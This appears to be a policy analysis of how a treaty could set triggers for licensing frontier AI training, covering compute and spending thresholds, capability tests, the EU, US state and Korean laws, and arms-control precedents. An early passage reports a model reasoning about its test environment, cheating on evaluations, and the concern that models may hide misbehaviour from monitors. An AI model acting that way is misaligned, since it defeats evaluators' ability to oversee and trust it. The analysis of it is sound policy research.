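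Even with agreement on scoring, the estimate would be uncertain. With cheating counted as failure, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the true figure could be above or below the 24-hour limit. States could require a license whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then need a license under every scoring method, since the two reported intervals end at 40 and 11,400 hours and the remaining estimate is already over 270 hours. But less data makes an interval wider, so a developer could need a license only because its model was tested too little.

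METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be right, but another government would find it much harder to check than a number.

A low score also warrants caution because METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment and is concerned that later models may learn to hide misbehaviour from their monitors. METR says that ruling this out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testing before deployment does not normally include. A low score is therefore weaker grounds for exempting a developer from a license than a high score is for requiring one.

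### Who runs the test

The nearest thing to an official capability trigger in American policy is in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

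Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The whole framework is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

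The government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that June went further than this voluntary framework. Anthropic's model had advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) dates OpenAI's limited preview to 26 June, more than a month before the benchmark was due. The administration was thus already restricting models for their capabilities, but had published no threshold from which developers could predict a restriction.

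The order does not define the level. The Congressional Research Service expects gaps in coverage if large developers decline to take part, if officials set narrow criteria, or if 30 days is too short. Rosen says nobody outside the government knows which factors will count or how much of the result the government will publish. Her colleague Theo Bearman would extend the tests beyond hacking to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and to automated AI research. He would also give outside evaluators a role, which they do not have under the order.

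Developers also set their own capability triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, defines High and Critical levels for dangerous abilities. In June, METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical for AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A company has little commercial reason to announce this, so the Astra finding is some evidence that developers can apply their own thresholds honestly, though no license depended on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for or disclose one. Outside testing does not fully solve this problem while it requires the developer's consent. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but cautions against treating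 the evaluation as formal oversight.

A secret national benchmark would be hard to use as a treaty trigger. Governments have reason to keep a hacking test secret, because publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to a chosen score. But if the United States kept its test secret, a company in another country could not work out whether it needed a license, and its government could not check that the United States applied the same threshold to its own companies. China would hardly accept a trigger that the National Security Agency controlled, and the United States would not accept a Chinese one. Close allies that already share intelligence might be able to use a secret test.

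A wider group of parties could agree on a public description of the dangerous ability and let each party keep its own tests secret. If one party's tests showed that a model had the ability, that party would notify the state responsible for the license, which would have to test the model itself within a fixed time. A false alarm would then delay the developer, but it could not by itself trigger a license requirement.

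The wording of such a description would also need care. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, his science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, which made it due on 28 November. No proposal appears to have become public by then. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, which reports Trump's claim on 28 November that the securities regulator would make the term mandatory, mentions none.

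For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people define, which covers even a spam filter. Scher and colleagues use superintelligence for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so an American official and the drafters of a treaty could use the same word for very different sets of models. The White House task force described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* may produce something more useful, since its report, due within 120 days, is to cover standards for advanced models.

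### Licensing the developer

A developer-based trigger depends on the company, which avoids the problem of testing. Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget before it starts a training run, and lawmakers can follow changes in the list of leading companies more easily than changes in how models work.

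They mainly argue that some of the danger lies outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a new algorithm that a company failed to protect. An employee might sabotage the systems that safety depends on. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination. In one of their examples, a developer has removed dangerous biological knowledge from its most capable model, which can act on its own, but keeps a weaker model that still has it. Testing each model separately could miss what the pair could do together. METR gives somewhat similar advice. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers a developer's internal incidents and whether the developer's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected.

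Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where an internal failure can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Drugs do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them product by product. A trigger tied to the company also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, which complicates any license attached to a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say what duties should follow. The options they describe would allow for a company license, since they range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants, which includes operating licenses.

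They recognise that a company might divide its spending among several corporate entities to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements. Banking regulators, for example, test whether companies are under common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be obvious.

That reply is good within the United States but much weaker across borders. Suppose a group spends $500 million through a company in A and $400 million through each of two companies in B and C. The total is $1.3 billion, but each authority sees full accounts only for the company on its own territory. Each could treat the group as a small developer unless the treaty required them to add the figures together, which would take a rule on which companies belong to a group and which state is its home. The Atlantic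 Council, a think tank in Washington, similarly argues that export controls on frontier AI that name specific companies already lag behind the market. It wants policy to cover subsidiaries, resellers and investors together, with disclosure of who ultimately owns them.

Accounting rules would also need to match. If a developer buys $1.2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over four years, its accounts show $300 million a year. A state that counts the full payment when it is made would require a license in the first year, while a state that follows the accounts would not. The treaty could settle this with a common definition of spending, but it would then need auditors to apply that definition in every member state.

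Compute is a better trigger than company size for state-run laboratories, whose spending is harder to measure. A ministry may supply the chips, a university may pay the staff, and the total may be secret. Other governments could dispute a reported figure but would have little to check it against. They have some chance of noticing a large training run, because it needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity.

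Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a spending threshold will miss those developers. They say they have no very good answer to this problem.

### Combining the triggers

States could require a license only when a developer meets more than one condition. ARI proposes covering a developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending condition keeps small companies exempt as compute gets cheaper. But the combined test misses every developer that either condition alone would miss. Requiring only one of the two conditions would miss fewer developers, but more harmless ones would need a license.

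Using the triggers in sequence is more promising, with compute as the initial filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, and capability tests to determine what the state then requires. The EU has built much of this into law. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have high-impact capabilities, but developers can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, explains that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, with no fixed figure. The think tank wants Congress to have the government's AI testing center develop a US definition that is also based on capability.

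Defining the category by comparison with the most advanced models keeps it current without an amendment every year. But a dangerous model could drop out of the category just because newer ones had overtaken it, without being any safer. A treaty on hacking or biological weapons would work better if it defined the category by the dangerous ability itself.

The table compares the combinations using five invented developers. The last column assumes that models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP are tested and that models below it can be designated.

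| Developer | 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion a year | ARI's two conditions | Filter, then tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard case, spending $2 billion a year on training | Covered | Covered | Covered | Tested |
| A group whose three companies each spend $500 million a year on training, one of them on a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered only if states add the three | Covered | Tested |
| An efficient laboratory with a run of 3×10²⁵ FLOP and a budget of $90 million | Missed | Missed | Missed | Tested |
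| A laboratory that distils a strong teacher model with 5×10²⁴ FLOP and $50 million | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed unless a regulator designates the model |
| A state laboratory with a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP and a secret budget | Covered | Unknown | Unknown | Tested if its government cooperates |

The sequence catches the most models but also takes the most work. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, tens of models could need testing, and Bearman already doubts that government evaluators alone can keep pace with developers. States could raise the threshold and rely more on designating individual models, but regulators can only designate a model they know about. They would mostly learn of a small developer's model from its release, an incident or another government.

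In the EU, the Commission has the power to designate, and its decision applies in every member state. A treaty would have to create a similar body or leave designation to each party. If each party decided for itself, the distilled model in the table could need a license in one country but not in another, even if both used the same compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules largely agree on what developers must do but differ in what they cover.

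## Whether states must agree on the trigger

If parties each set their own compute threshold, they would disagree over far more models than if they each only designated individual models. Treaty drafters have generally chosen lower thresholds than lawmakers have.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the lowest trigger. Scholefield and colleagues record the figures in three more proposals: Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, and the plan of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI. The table compares these figures with those in the draft by Scher and colleagues and in five laws.

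| Law or proposal | Trigger | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the developer may contest | Notice to the Commission, and a duty to assess and reduce risks |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar duties, incident reports within 72 hours, and a disclosure statement |
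| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar duties to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, and state-of-the-art technology, and potential for widespread, serious impact | A risk management program, an incident response system, and documents for the ministry |
| Miotti's draft | 10²¹ FLOP | Proof that the developer follows safeguards |
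| | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| TAISC draft | 10²³ FLOP | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| | 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | National regulation to common standards |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP, along with other criteria | Evaluations that decide whether development may continue |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²² FLOP | Written approval before training, then monitoring |
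| | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | Prohibition |

None of the five laws requires a license. New York's comes closest. The amended text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but need not show that the model is safe. The regulator may fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year. This is registration, and a company of that size could easily afford to ignore it. The engrossed version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, contains the same requirement with yearly renewal.

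Scher and colleagues describe a license more precisely than the other proposals do. Under their draft, inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the training facility, must approve a run in writing before it starts, and either side may refuse. The draft's technical body may also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

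Two drafts can set the same limit and still prohibit different training runs. Miotti's draft and the one by Scher and colleagues both prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Miotti counts 32-bit operations directly, while Scher and colleagues convert them to 16-bit equivalents. A run of 8×10²³ 32-bit operations is therefore legal with safeguards under Miotti's draft but illegal under the other, where the conversion puts it over the limit.

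### Three degrees of agreement

Under a uniform trigger, every party applies the same test and none may adopt a stricter or looser one. The case for this is strongest between rivals. The United States and China would each be reluctant to accept a limit that bound the other less tightly, and a single number is the easiest limit to compare. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that such caps prevent disputes over what vaguer wording means. Governments can still dispute whether someone has exceeded the number. The 1974 treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

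A uniform trigger also stops a party from setting a threshold that only its foreign competitors exceed. Suppose State X requires licenses for models sold in its market above a training-compute threshold. If its own companies train at 2×10²⁵ FLOP and their foreign rivals at 5×10²⁵, X could set the threshold at 3×10²⁵, and only the foreign companies would have to apply.

A common floor is a minimum trigger that every party must apply and may make stricter. With a compute threshold, the floor is the highest figure a party may choose. If it is 10²⁶ FLOP, a party may start requiring licenses at 10²⁵ but may not wait until 10²⁷. Article XI of Miotti's draft has this effect, since it lets parties regulate systems below the treaty's thresholds and add their own criteria, such as benchmark results. A floor guarantees some coverage in every party without forcing cautious states to relax their laws,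 as a uniform trigger would. A government that considers 10²⁶ much too high could still sign and set a lower threshold.

Under the loosest agreement, states would promise to license models that could cause large-scale harm, but each would choose its own test. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others that comes close to this, with limits set at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of a FLOP count. Letting each state choose makes most sense if nobody yet knows which trigger works, because different tests would produce evidence about which models each one catches. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about American states, which they think can try out new policies while working toward harmonization.

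Belfield expects agreement to follow national practice. In his scheme, governments first require notice of frontier training runs, then a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually approval. States could import advanced chips only if his proposed international agency had certified their regimes. Governments could start without first agreeing on a common numerical trigger.

In the standard case, the choice determines whether the model needs a license under C's law. Setting aside for now which state issues the license, suppose the treaty's figure is 10²⁶ FLOP for all training, B would prefer 10²⁵, and C would prefer 10²⁷. Under a uniform trigger, the planned total of 1.1×10²⁶ passes the threshold in both states. The same is true under a floor, but B may also license smaller runs. Under national discretion, the model needs a license under B's law but not under C's, so the post-training in C can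 go ahead without one.

### Whether developers would move

The usual argument for agreeing on a trigger is that developers may otherwise move to the state with the weakest requirements. Economists have long studied whether factories move to avoid strict environmental rules, a pattern they call the pollution haven effect.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinational companies from 1966 to 1999. Amendments to the Clean Air Act regulated some plants more strictly than others, so Hanna compared companies by their exposure to the stricter rules. Regulated companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Heavily regulated companies did not put a disproportionate share of the new investment into developing countries.

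*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Levinson and Taylor estimated that, in the twenty industries hit hardest by regulation, it had raised net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the total growth in trade.

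Both studies found that production moved, and moved substantially where the burden was heavy. Hanna's finding on developing countries suggests that companies did not just go where the rules were weakest. A factory needs workers, suppliers and roads, which a state with lax regulation may lack.

AI training is easier to move in one respect, because a developer can rent machines abroad and run them remotely without moving its staff. Chinese developers did this to use restricted chips until the US Commerce Department stepped in. But they were avoiding a rule that denied them the chips altogether, and a license that most applicants obtained would give developers less reason to move training abroad.

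The cost of waiting for a license gives some idea of how much a developer would gain by moving to another state. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 15,600 chips needed to complete the pre-training run in B in ninety days would cost about $490 million. If the chips last four years, each idle month wastes about $10 million, not counting power and buildings. A developer with billions to spend would hardly move to avoid that loss, but it might move if it expected a refusal, or a six-month wait while a competitor trained.

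A state that offers lax licensing must still obtain the chips for a large training run before it can attract one. These chips are scarce, and American export controls restrict their sale. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI hardware supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

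How many states must agree therefore depends on the threshold. At half an H100's peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days takes about 26,000 chips, which would cost roughly $800 million at the same price. Few countries have a data center of that size available, and agreement among them would cover nearly all such runs. A run of 10²² FLOP takes sixteen chips about fifteen days. Almost any country could host it, so a trigger that low would work only if almost every country took part. Scher and colleagues accept this and want their draft to apply worldwide. It prohibits clusters with more computing power than sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities.

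If the trigger were 10²⁶ FLOP, agreement among a few countries would be enough today but may not be later. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, dangerous training will fit into smaller data centers, and more states will have to join to cover it.

### Harm abroad and the case for a floor

One state's lax rules can affect another even if no developer moves. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers favour international agreements partly because national borders cannot contain the harm AI might do. Somebody could use a model trained legally in one state to attack a hospital in another, whatever the second state's threshold is. It is hard to dispute that harm can cross borders in this way for the dangers that most licensing proposals address, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

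The safety argument for agreeing on a trigger supports a minimum more than a uniform trigger. State Y suffers if state X licenses too little, but Y doesn't become less safe if X licenses more than Y would. Y may have commercial objections if X is strict, particularly if X uses its threshold against foreign companies, but a treaty can address discrimination without setting every state's threshold.

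Agreement also matters more for a prohibition than for a license. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer might take a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. An incomplete ban would therefore only delay the development it prohibits. Under a licensing scheme, most runs would presumably go ahead after review, and a state that reviewed them carefully would gain something from its own safeguards even if a neighbour had none.

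Even with a floor, developers can avoid a stricter party's license by moving some runs elsewhere. If the floor is 10²⁶ FLOP and party B requires licenses from 10²⁵, a developer planning a run of 6×10²⁵ can avoid B's license by going to a party that applies only the floor. B loses the investment, and the model may still reach its citizens. But the parties have already agreed to tolerate unlicensed runs of that size. If B cannot accept that, it has to persuade the others to lower the floor or control which models enter its market. A uniform trigger at 10²⁶ would give B even less control, since B could not require a license for the run even if it took place in B.

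Deciding whether a national law meets the floor is harder. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they don't all cover the same models. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model must meet all three of the Korean conditions. A model trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP that is no longer state of the art would therefore be exempt from the safety duties in South Korea but not in California. If a treaty set a floor of 10²⁶ FLOP with no further conditions, Korea's test would not meet it, despite using the same number.

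A party could add an alternative test that covered more models and still meet the treaty's minimum, but an extra condition, such as a revenue limit, would put it below that minimum. In California, for example, a start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a transparency report but not write a safety framework. The treaty would have to state which exemptions parties may grant, or companies would look for the party with the most generous ones.

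Leaving the trigger to each state would also allow disagreement about which risks licensing should address. The three American laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons or loss of control. South Korea also counts effects on fundamental rights. Both sides could agree to license dangerous models but mean different things by "dangerous."

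### Agreement without a treaty

Legislatures can also adopt the same trigger by copying one another. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York replaced its own compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with California's revenue test of $500 million. Illinois then followed both states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state-level model. South Korea's government took the American figure into account when it settled on 10²⁶ operations, and its law and enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

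New York also cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Legislators may have feared losing developers, or may have wanted rules consistent with California's, which the companies already had to follow. Illinois, by contrast, requires yearly independent audits, which the other two states do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Sharing a trigger with the other states evidently did not stop Illinois from demanding more of the developers it covered.

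California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, also requires the state's Department of Technology to consider thresholds in international standards when it reviews the law's definitions each year. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

These laws impose fairly light duties, though, and three of them come from states within one country, where the same companies lobby every legislature. A government that could refuse a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would face more pressure to choose a threshold that suited its own industry. Governments copying one another might still produce a common threshold for notification, which a treaty could later turn into a minimum for licenses.

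### A shared list with national licenses

Export controls are a long-running example of states that share a trigger but issue their own licenses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has 42 participating states. It is a political commitment without the force of a treaty. Its members agree by consensus on one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into national law and decides for itself whether to license a particular export.

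Members report certain refusals to one another to discourage companies from seeking out the most lenient licensing authority. A state that approves an export essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years is also supposed to tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. No one can overrule the approval.

A frontier AI treaty could easily copy this rule. If one party refused to license a training run, it would notify the others, and any party that later licensed essentially the same run would have to explain why. The treaty would need to define "essentially the same", because a developer could change the data or the size of the model between applications. But even an imperfect rule would make it harder for a developer to hide a refusal from the next authority.

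A common list can be slow to become law, as the members' controls on hacking tools show. In 2013 they agreed to control certain items connected with intrusion software, which defeats a computer's protections and extracts data or changes how the computer works. The EU applied the control from the end of 2014. The United States published a draft rule in 2015 but dropped it after security researchers objected that it would obstruct ordinary defensive work. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the United States adopted the controls in October 2021. For almost seven years, therefore, an export could need a license in France but not under the equivalent American control, although both governments had agreed to the same entry.

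The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its common control list by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology without waiting for agreement on that list, and it eased licensing for exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. Several allies had already introduced similar controls or soon did. A smaller group can evidently keep a trigger aligned when the larger one cannot, but only if its governments already trust one another.

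### Thresholds by weight

Many dangerous chemicals also have lawful uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare industrial plants that handle more than a set amount of them in a year. The convention sorts these chemicals into schedules by their danger and commercial use, and sets higher thresholds for less dangerous ones.

| Chemical | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
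|---|---|---|
| BZ, an agent that incapacitates people | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2, used to make toxic chemicals | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which industry uses in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government collects the figures from its companies and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Declarations cover planned activity as well as past production, much as SB 53 covers computing power that a developer intends to use. When a plant exceeds the declaration threshold, other states learn of it, and a larger amount makes the plant subject to inspection. The convention does not require a license for exceeding the threshold.

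This two-step approach would suit AI. Parties could agree on a low FLOP figure for declarations and a higher one for licenses. A state reluctant to let anybody refuse its companies a license might still accept a common duty to declare. Declarations would also give the parties data on training runs just below the license threshold, which they would need to judge whether it is still right.

Even a threshold in kilograms needs rules on what to weigh. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not specify the concentration at which mixtures containing some Schedule 2 chemicals would count, and members applied different cut-offs. They agreed on guidelines for the most toxic of these chemicals only in 2009, twelve years after the convention took effect. Disagreements over fine-tuning, synthetic data and numerical precision could likewise lead states to apply the same FLOP threshold differently, and developers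 can change their training methods faster than chemical plants can change their products.

The analogy with chemical thresholds fails over time. A kilogram of BZ is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, so negotiators could leave the chemical thresholds alone for decades and still control what they had meant to control. A given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so AI negotiators would have to keep revising a compute threshold to do the same.

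### Keeping the number current

A common threshold is useful only if the parties can change it in time. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler think thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. No existing procedure revises them that often.

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law across the EU. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature has to pass it. South Korea's government set its figure in a decree, which it can amend without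 a new act.

Miotti's draft requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The articles that create these meetings give no voting rule, so they don't settle how the parties would adopt a change. The draft leaves later adjustments to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the director-general of its technical body could change a FLOP threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

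If the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, which is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, the effect of each delay is easy to calculate.

| Time before the new figure applies | Example | FLOP that then matches the original 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Length of an emergency change in Scher and colleagues' draft | 9.1×10²⁵ |
| 3 months | EU objection period | 7.6×10²⁵ |
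| 6 months | EU objection period with an extension | 5.8×10²⁵ |
| 12 months | Wait for the next yearly conference | 3.3×10²⁵ |
| 27 months | Addition of Novichok agents to the chemical schedules | 8.4×10²⁴ |

The last row runs from March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, to June 2020, when the revised list took effect. This first change to the schedules used a simplified procedure meant for technical matters. Over a delay that long, the compute needed for an equivalent training run would fall by a factor of twelve. Over the EU's three-month objection period, it would fall by only about a quarter, which is small compared with the uncertainty in measuring compute. The objection period matters less than the time governments take to decide they want a change, and the Commission has had its power to act since 2024.

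Governments may disagree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some states would want to raise the threshold as those models appear, and others would want to lower it as methods improve. If changes require consensus, the threshold would then stay the same.

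The Wassenaar members' dual-use list controls computers above a certain speed, and they have raised that limit several times as ordinary computers became faster. Raising a limit is easier to agree on because it reduces the burden on exporters. Lowering an AI threshold would instead add license applications, and would often cover a company that had planned to stay just below the old one.

A treaty could lower the threshold each year by a published factor unless the parties voted to stop it. A party that wanted to keep the old figure would then have to win a vote. Many more models would need licenses as the threshold fell, so the parties would probably accept this only if they could also exempt models that tests had shown to be well behind the frontier.

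Scher and colleagues' draft would give two governments a veto, so a change that either saw as aimed at its own companies would lapse after thirty days. Neither the two governments' November agreement on military decisions nor their planned channel for incident warnings requires a common license trigger, though officials running the channel would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report.

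## Licensing by place of training

Under the host-state rule, the state where the training hardware is located decides whether a training run may go ahead. In the standard case, B would license the pre-training and C the post-training. A, the developer's home state, and D, the market state, would have no say in either decision.

The argument for licensing by place of training is that large training runs need large sites, which are hard for a government to miss, and that only the state where a site stands can inspect it or shut it down. If both claims are true, the host state should issue the license, because no other state could enforce one. Few proposals rely on this argument alone. Belfield wants each government to cover both training on its territory and training by companies headquartered there. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prevent forbidden development "within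 their borders and jurisdictions".

### Whether large runs need visible sites

Belfield stresses that the infrastructure behind frontier AI is large, visible and expensive. In 2024 he projected that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030 and would need about 5 gigawatts, roughly what a city of a million people uses. *83 дня вместо нескольких лет* (2026), a Russian report whose title means "83 days instead of several years", describes a site of that general kind, which SpaceX is building on 444 acres near Starbase in Texas. Images show bare land on 4 September 2026 and several large buildings on 26 November.

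The Texas site will have its own gas-fired power plant of about 750 megawatts and no connection to the public grid, so an official who watched only for grid applications would have missed it. But the government had notice, because the company had to file documents about its turbines with the state's environmental regulator.

A training run is much harder to detect than a building. A ninety-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 26,000 H100 chips, which draw roughly 18 megawatts at up to 700 watts each. Cooling and other equipment may double that, to about a twentieth of the power planned for the Texas site. A host state would know that the site existed, but would need the operator's records to learn that someone there had started a run large enough to require a license. A ninety-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 2,600 chips, so the premise weakens if states lower the threshold as methods improve.

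Training sites may also become harder to spot. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the United Arab Emirates had planned a single 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi. After Iranian missiles and drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf, officials began to favor a network of sites across the country, some underground. The Emirati government would still know where all the sites were, but other parties to a treaty would find it harder to check that the UAE was licensing everything it should.

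### Whether only the host can inspect and shut down

Only the host state can lawfully stop a training run when the developer refuses to cooperate. It can cut the power without asking anyone abroad, while other states need its consent before they send inspectors. The developer's engineers can also stop a run from another country, and their home state can order them to, but that works only if the developer cooperates.

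A host needs more than a right of entry to inspect a data center, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at racks of chips whether they are training one very large model or serving thousands of customers. The host also needs the operator's logs, the developer's own account of the run, and some way to compare them. Trager and colleagues assume that regulators will have the technical means to check that a project ran on the hardware named in its application.

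A host can also give up its right of entry. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center since 2019, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. Gulf states have shown interest in similar "digital embassies", though none has one yet. If a host granted such immunity to a large training cluster, it would have to license runs it had no right to inspect. A treaty could forbid such grants for any site able to train above the threshold, or move the licensing duty to the state that controls access.

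Even if only the host can act against a site, another state could make the decision and ask the host to enforce it, as police in one country arrest suspects for another. Giving both tasks to the host is quicker, since the authority that finds a breach can stop the run the same day. But the host gains the investment from a run, while the model may do harm anywhere. The host's control is also brief, because once pre-training ends in B and the developer copies the parameters to C, B can no longer check who has access to them. B would have to attach its conditions to the run itself, such as tests on checkpoints, and require proof of secure storage before the parameters leave.

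### The nuclear precedent

States have licensed nuclear power plants by location for decades. The main treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), has been in force since 1996. Its preamble places responsibility for nuclear safety on "the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". Each party must have a licensing system, prohibit unlicensed operation, inspect plants, and be able to suspend or revoke licenses.

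The convention also requires the regulator to have adequate powers, competence, money and staff, and the state to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Parties report on how they have carried out these duties, and the others review the reports at meetings no more than three years apart. A state planning a new plant must consult neighbours that the plant is likely to affect, but it does not need their agreement. The treaty sets out principles and leaves detailed standards to guidelines that experts can update. An AI treaty could copy nearly all of these provisions.

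The comparison with nuclear plants fails because a company licensed to train a model may use a facility only briefly. The convention requires safety assessments before construction and throughout the plant's life, and puts prime responsibility on the license holder, which runs the plant for decades. A foreign company can rent a data center remotely for three months and leave with the trained model, but it cannot use a reactor this way. The license holder for a training run may never have had an employee in the country, and the owner of the building may not know what the model is for.

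Reactors and AI models also differ in where they cause harm. Fallout from a reactor spreads from a known point, so the state with the plant bears much of the harm and its neighbours can tell that they are exposed. A trained model is a file that can harm people far from the machines that produced it. Nuclear licensing is therefore a better precedent for licensing the data center, which some proposals do separately, than for licensing the training run.

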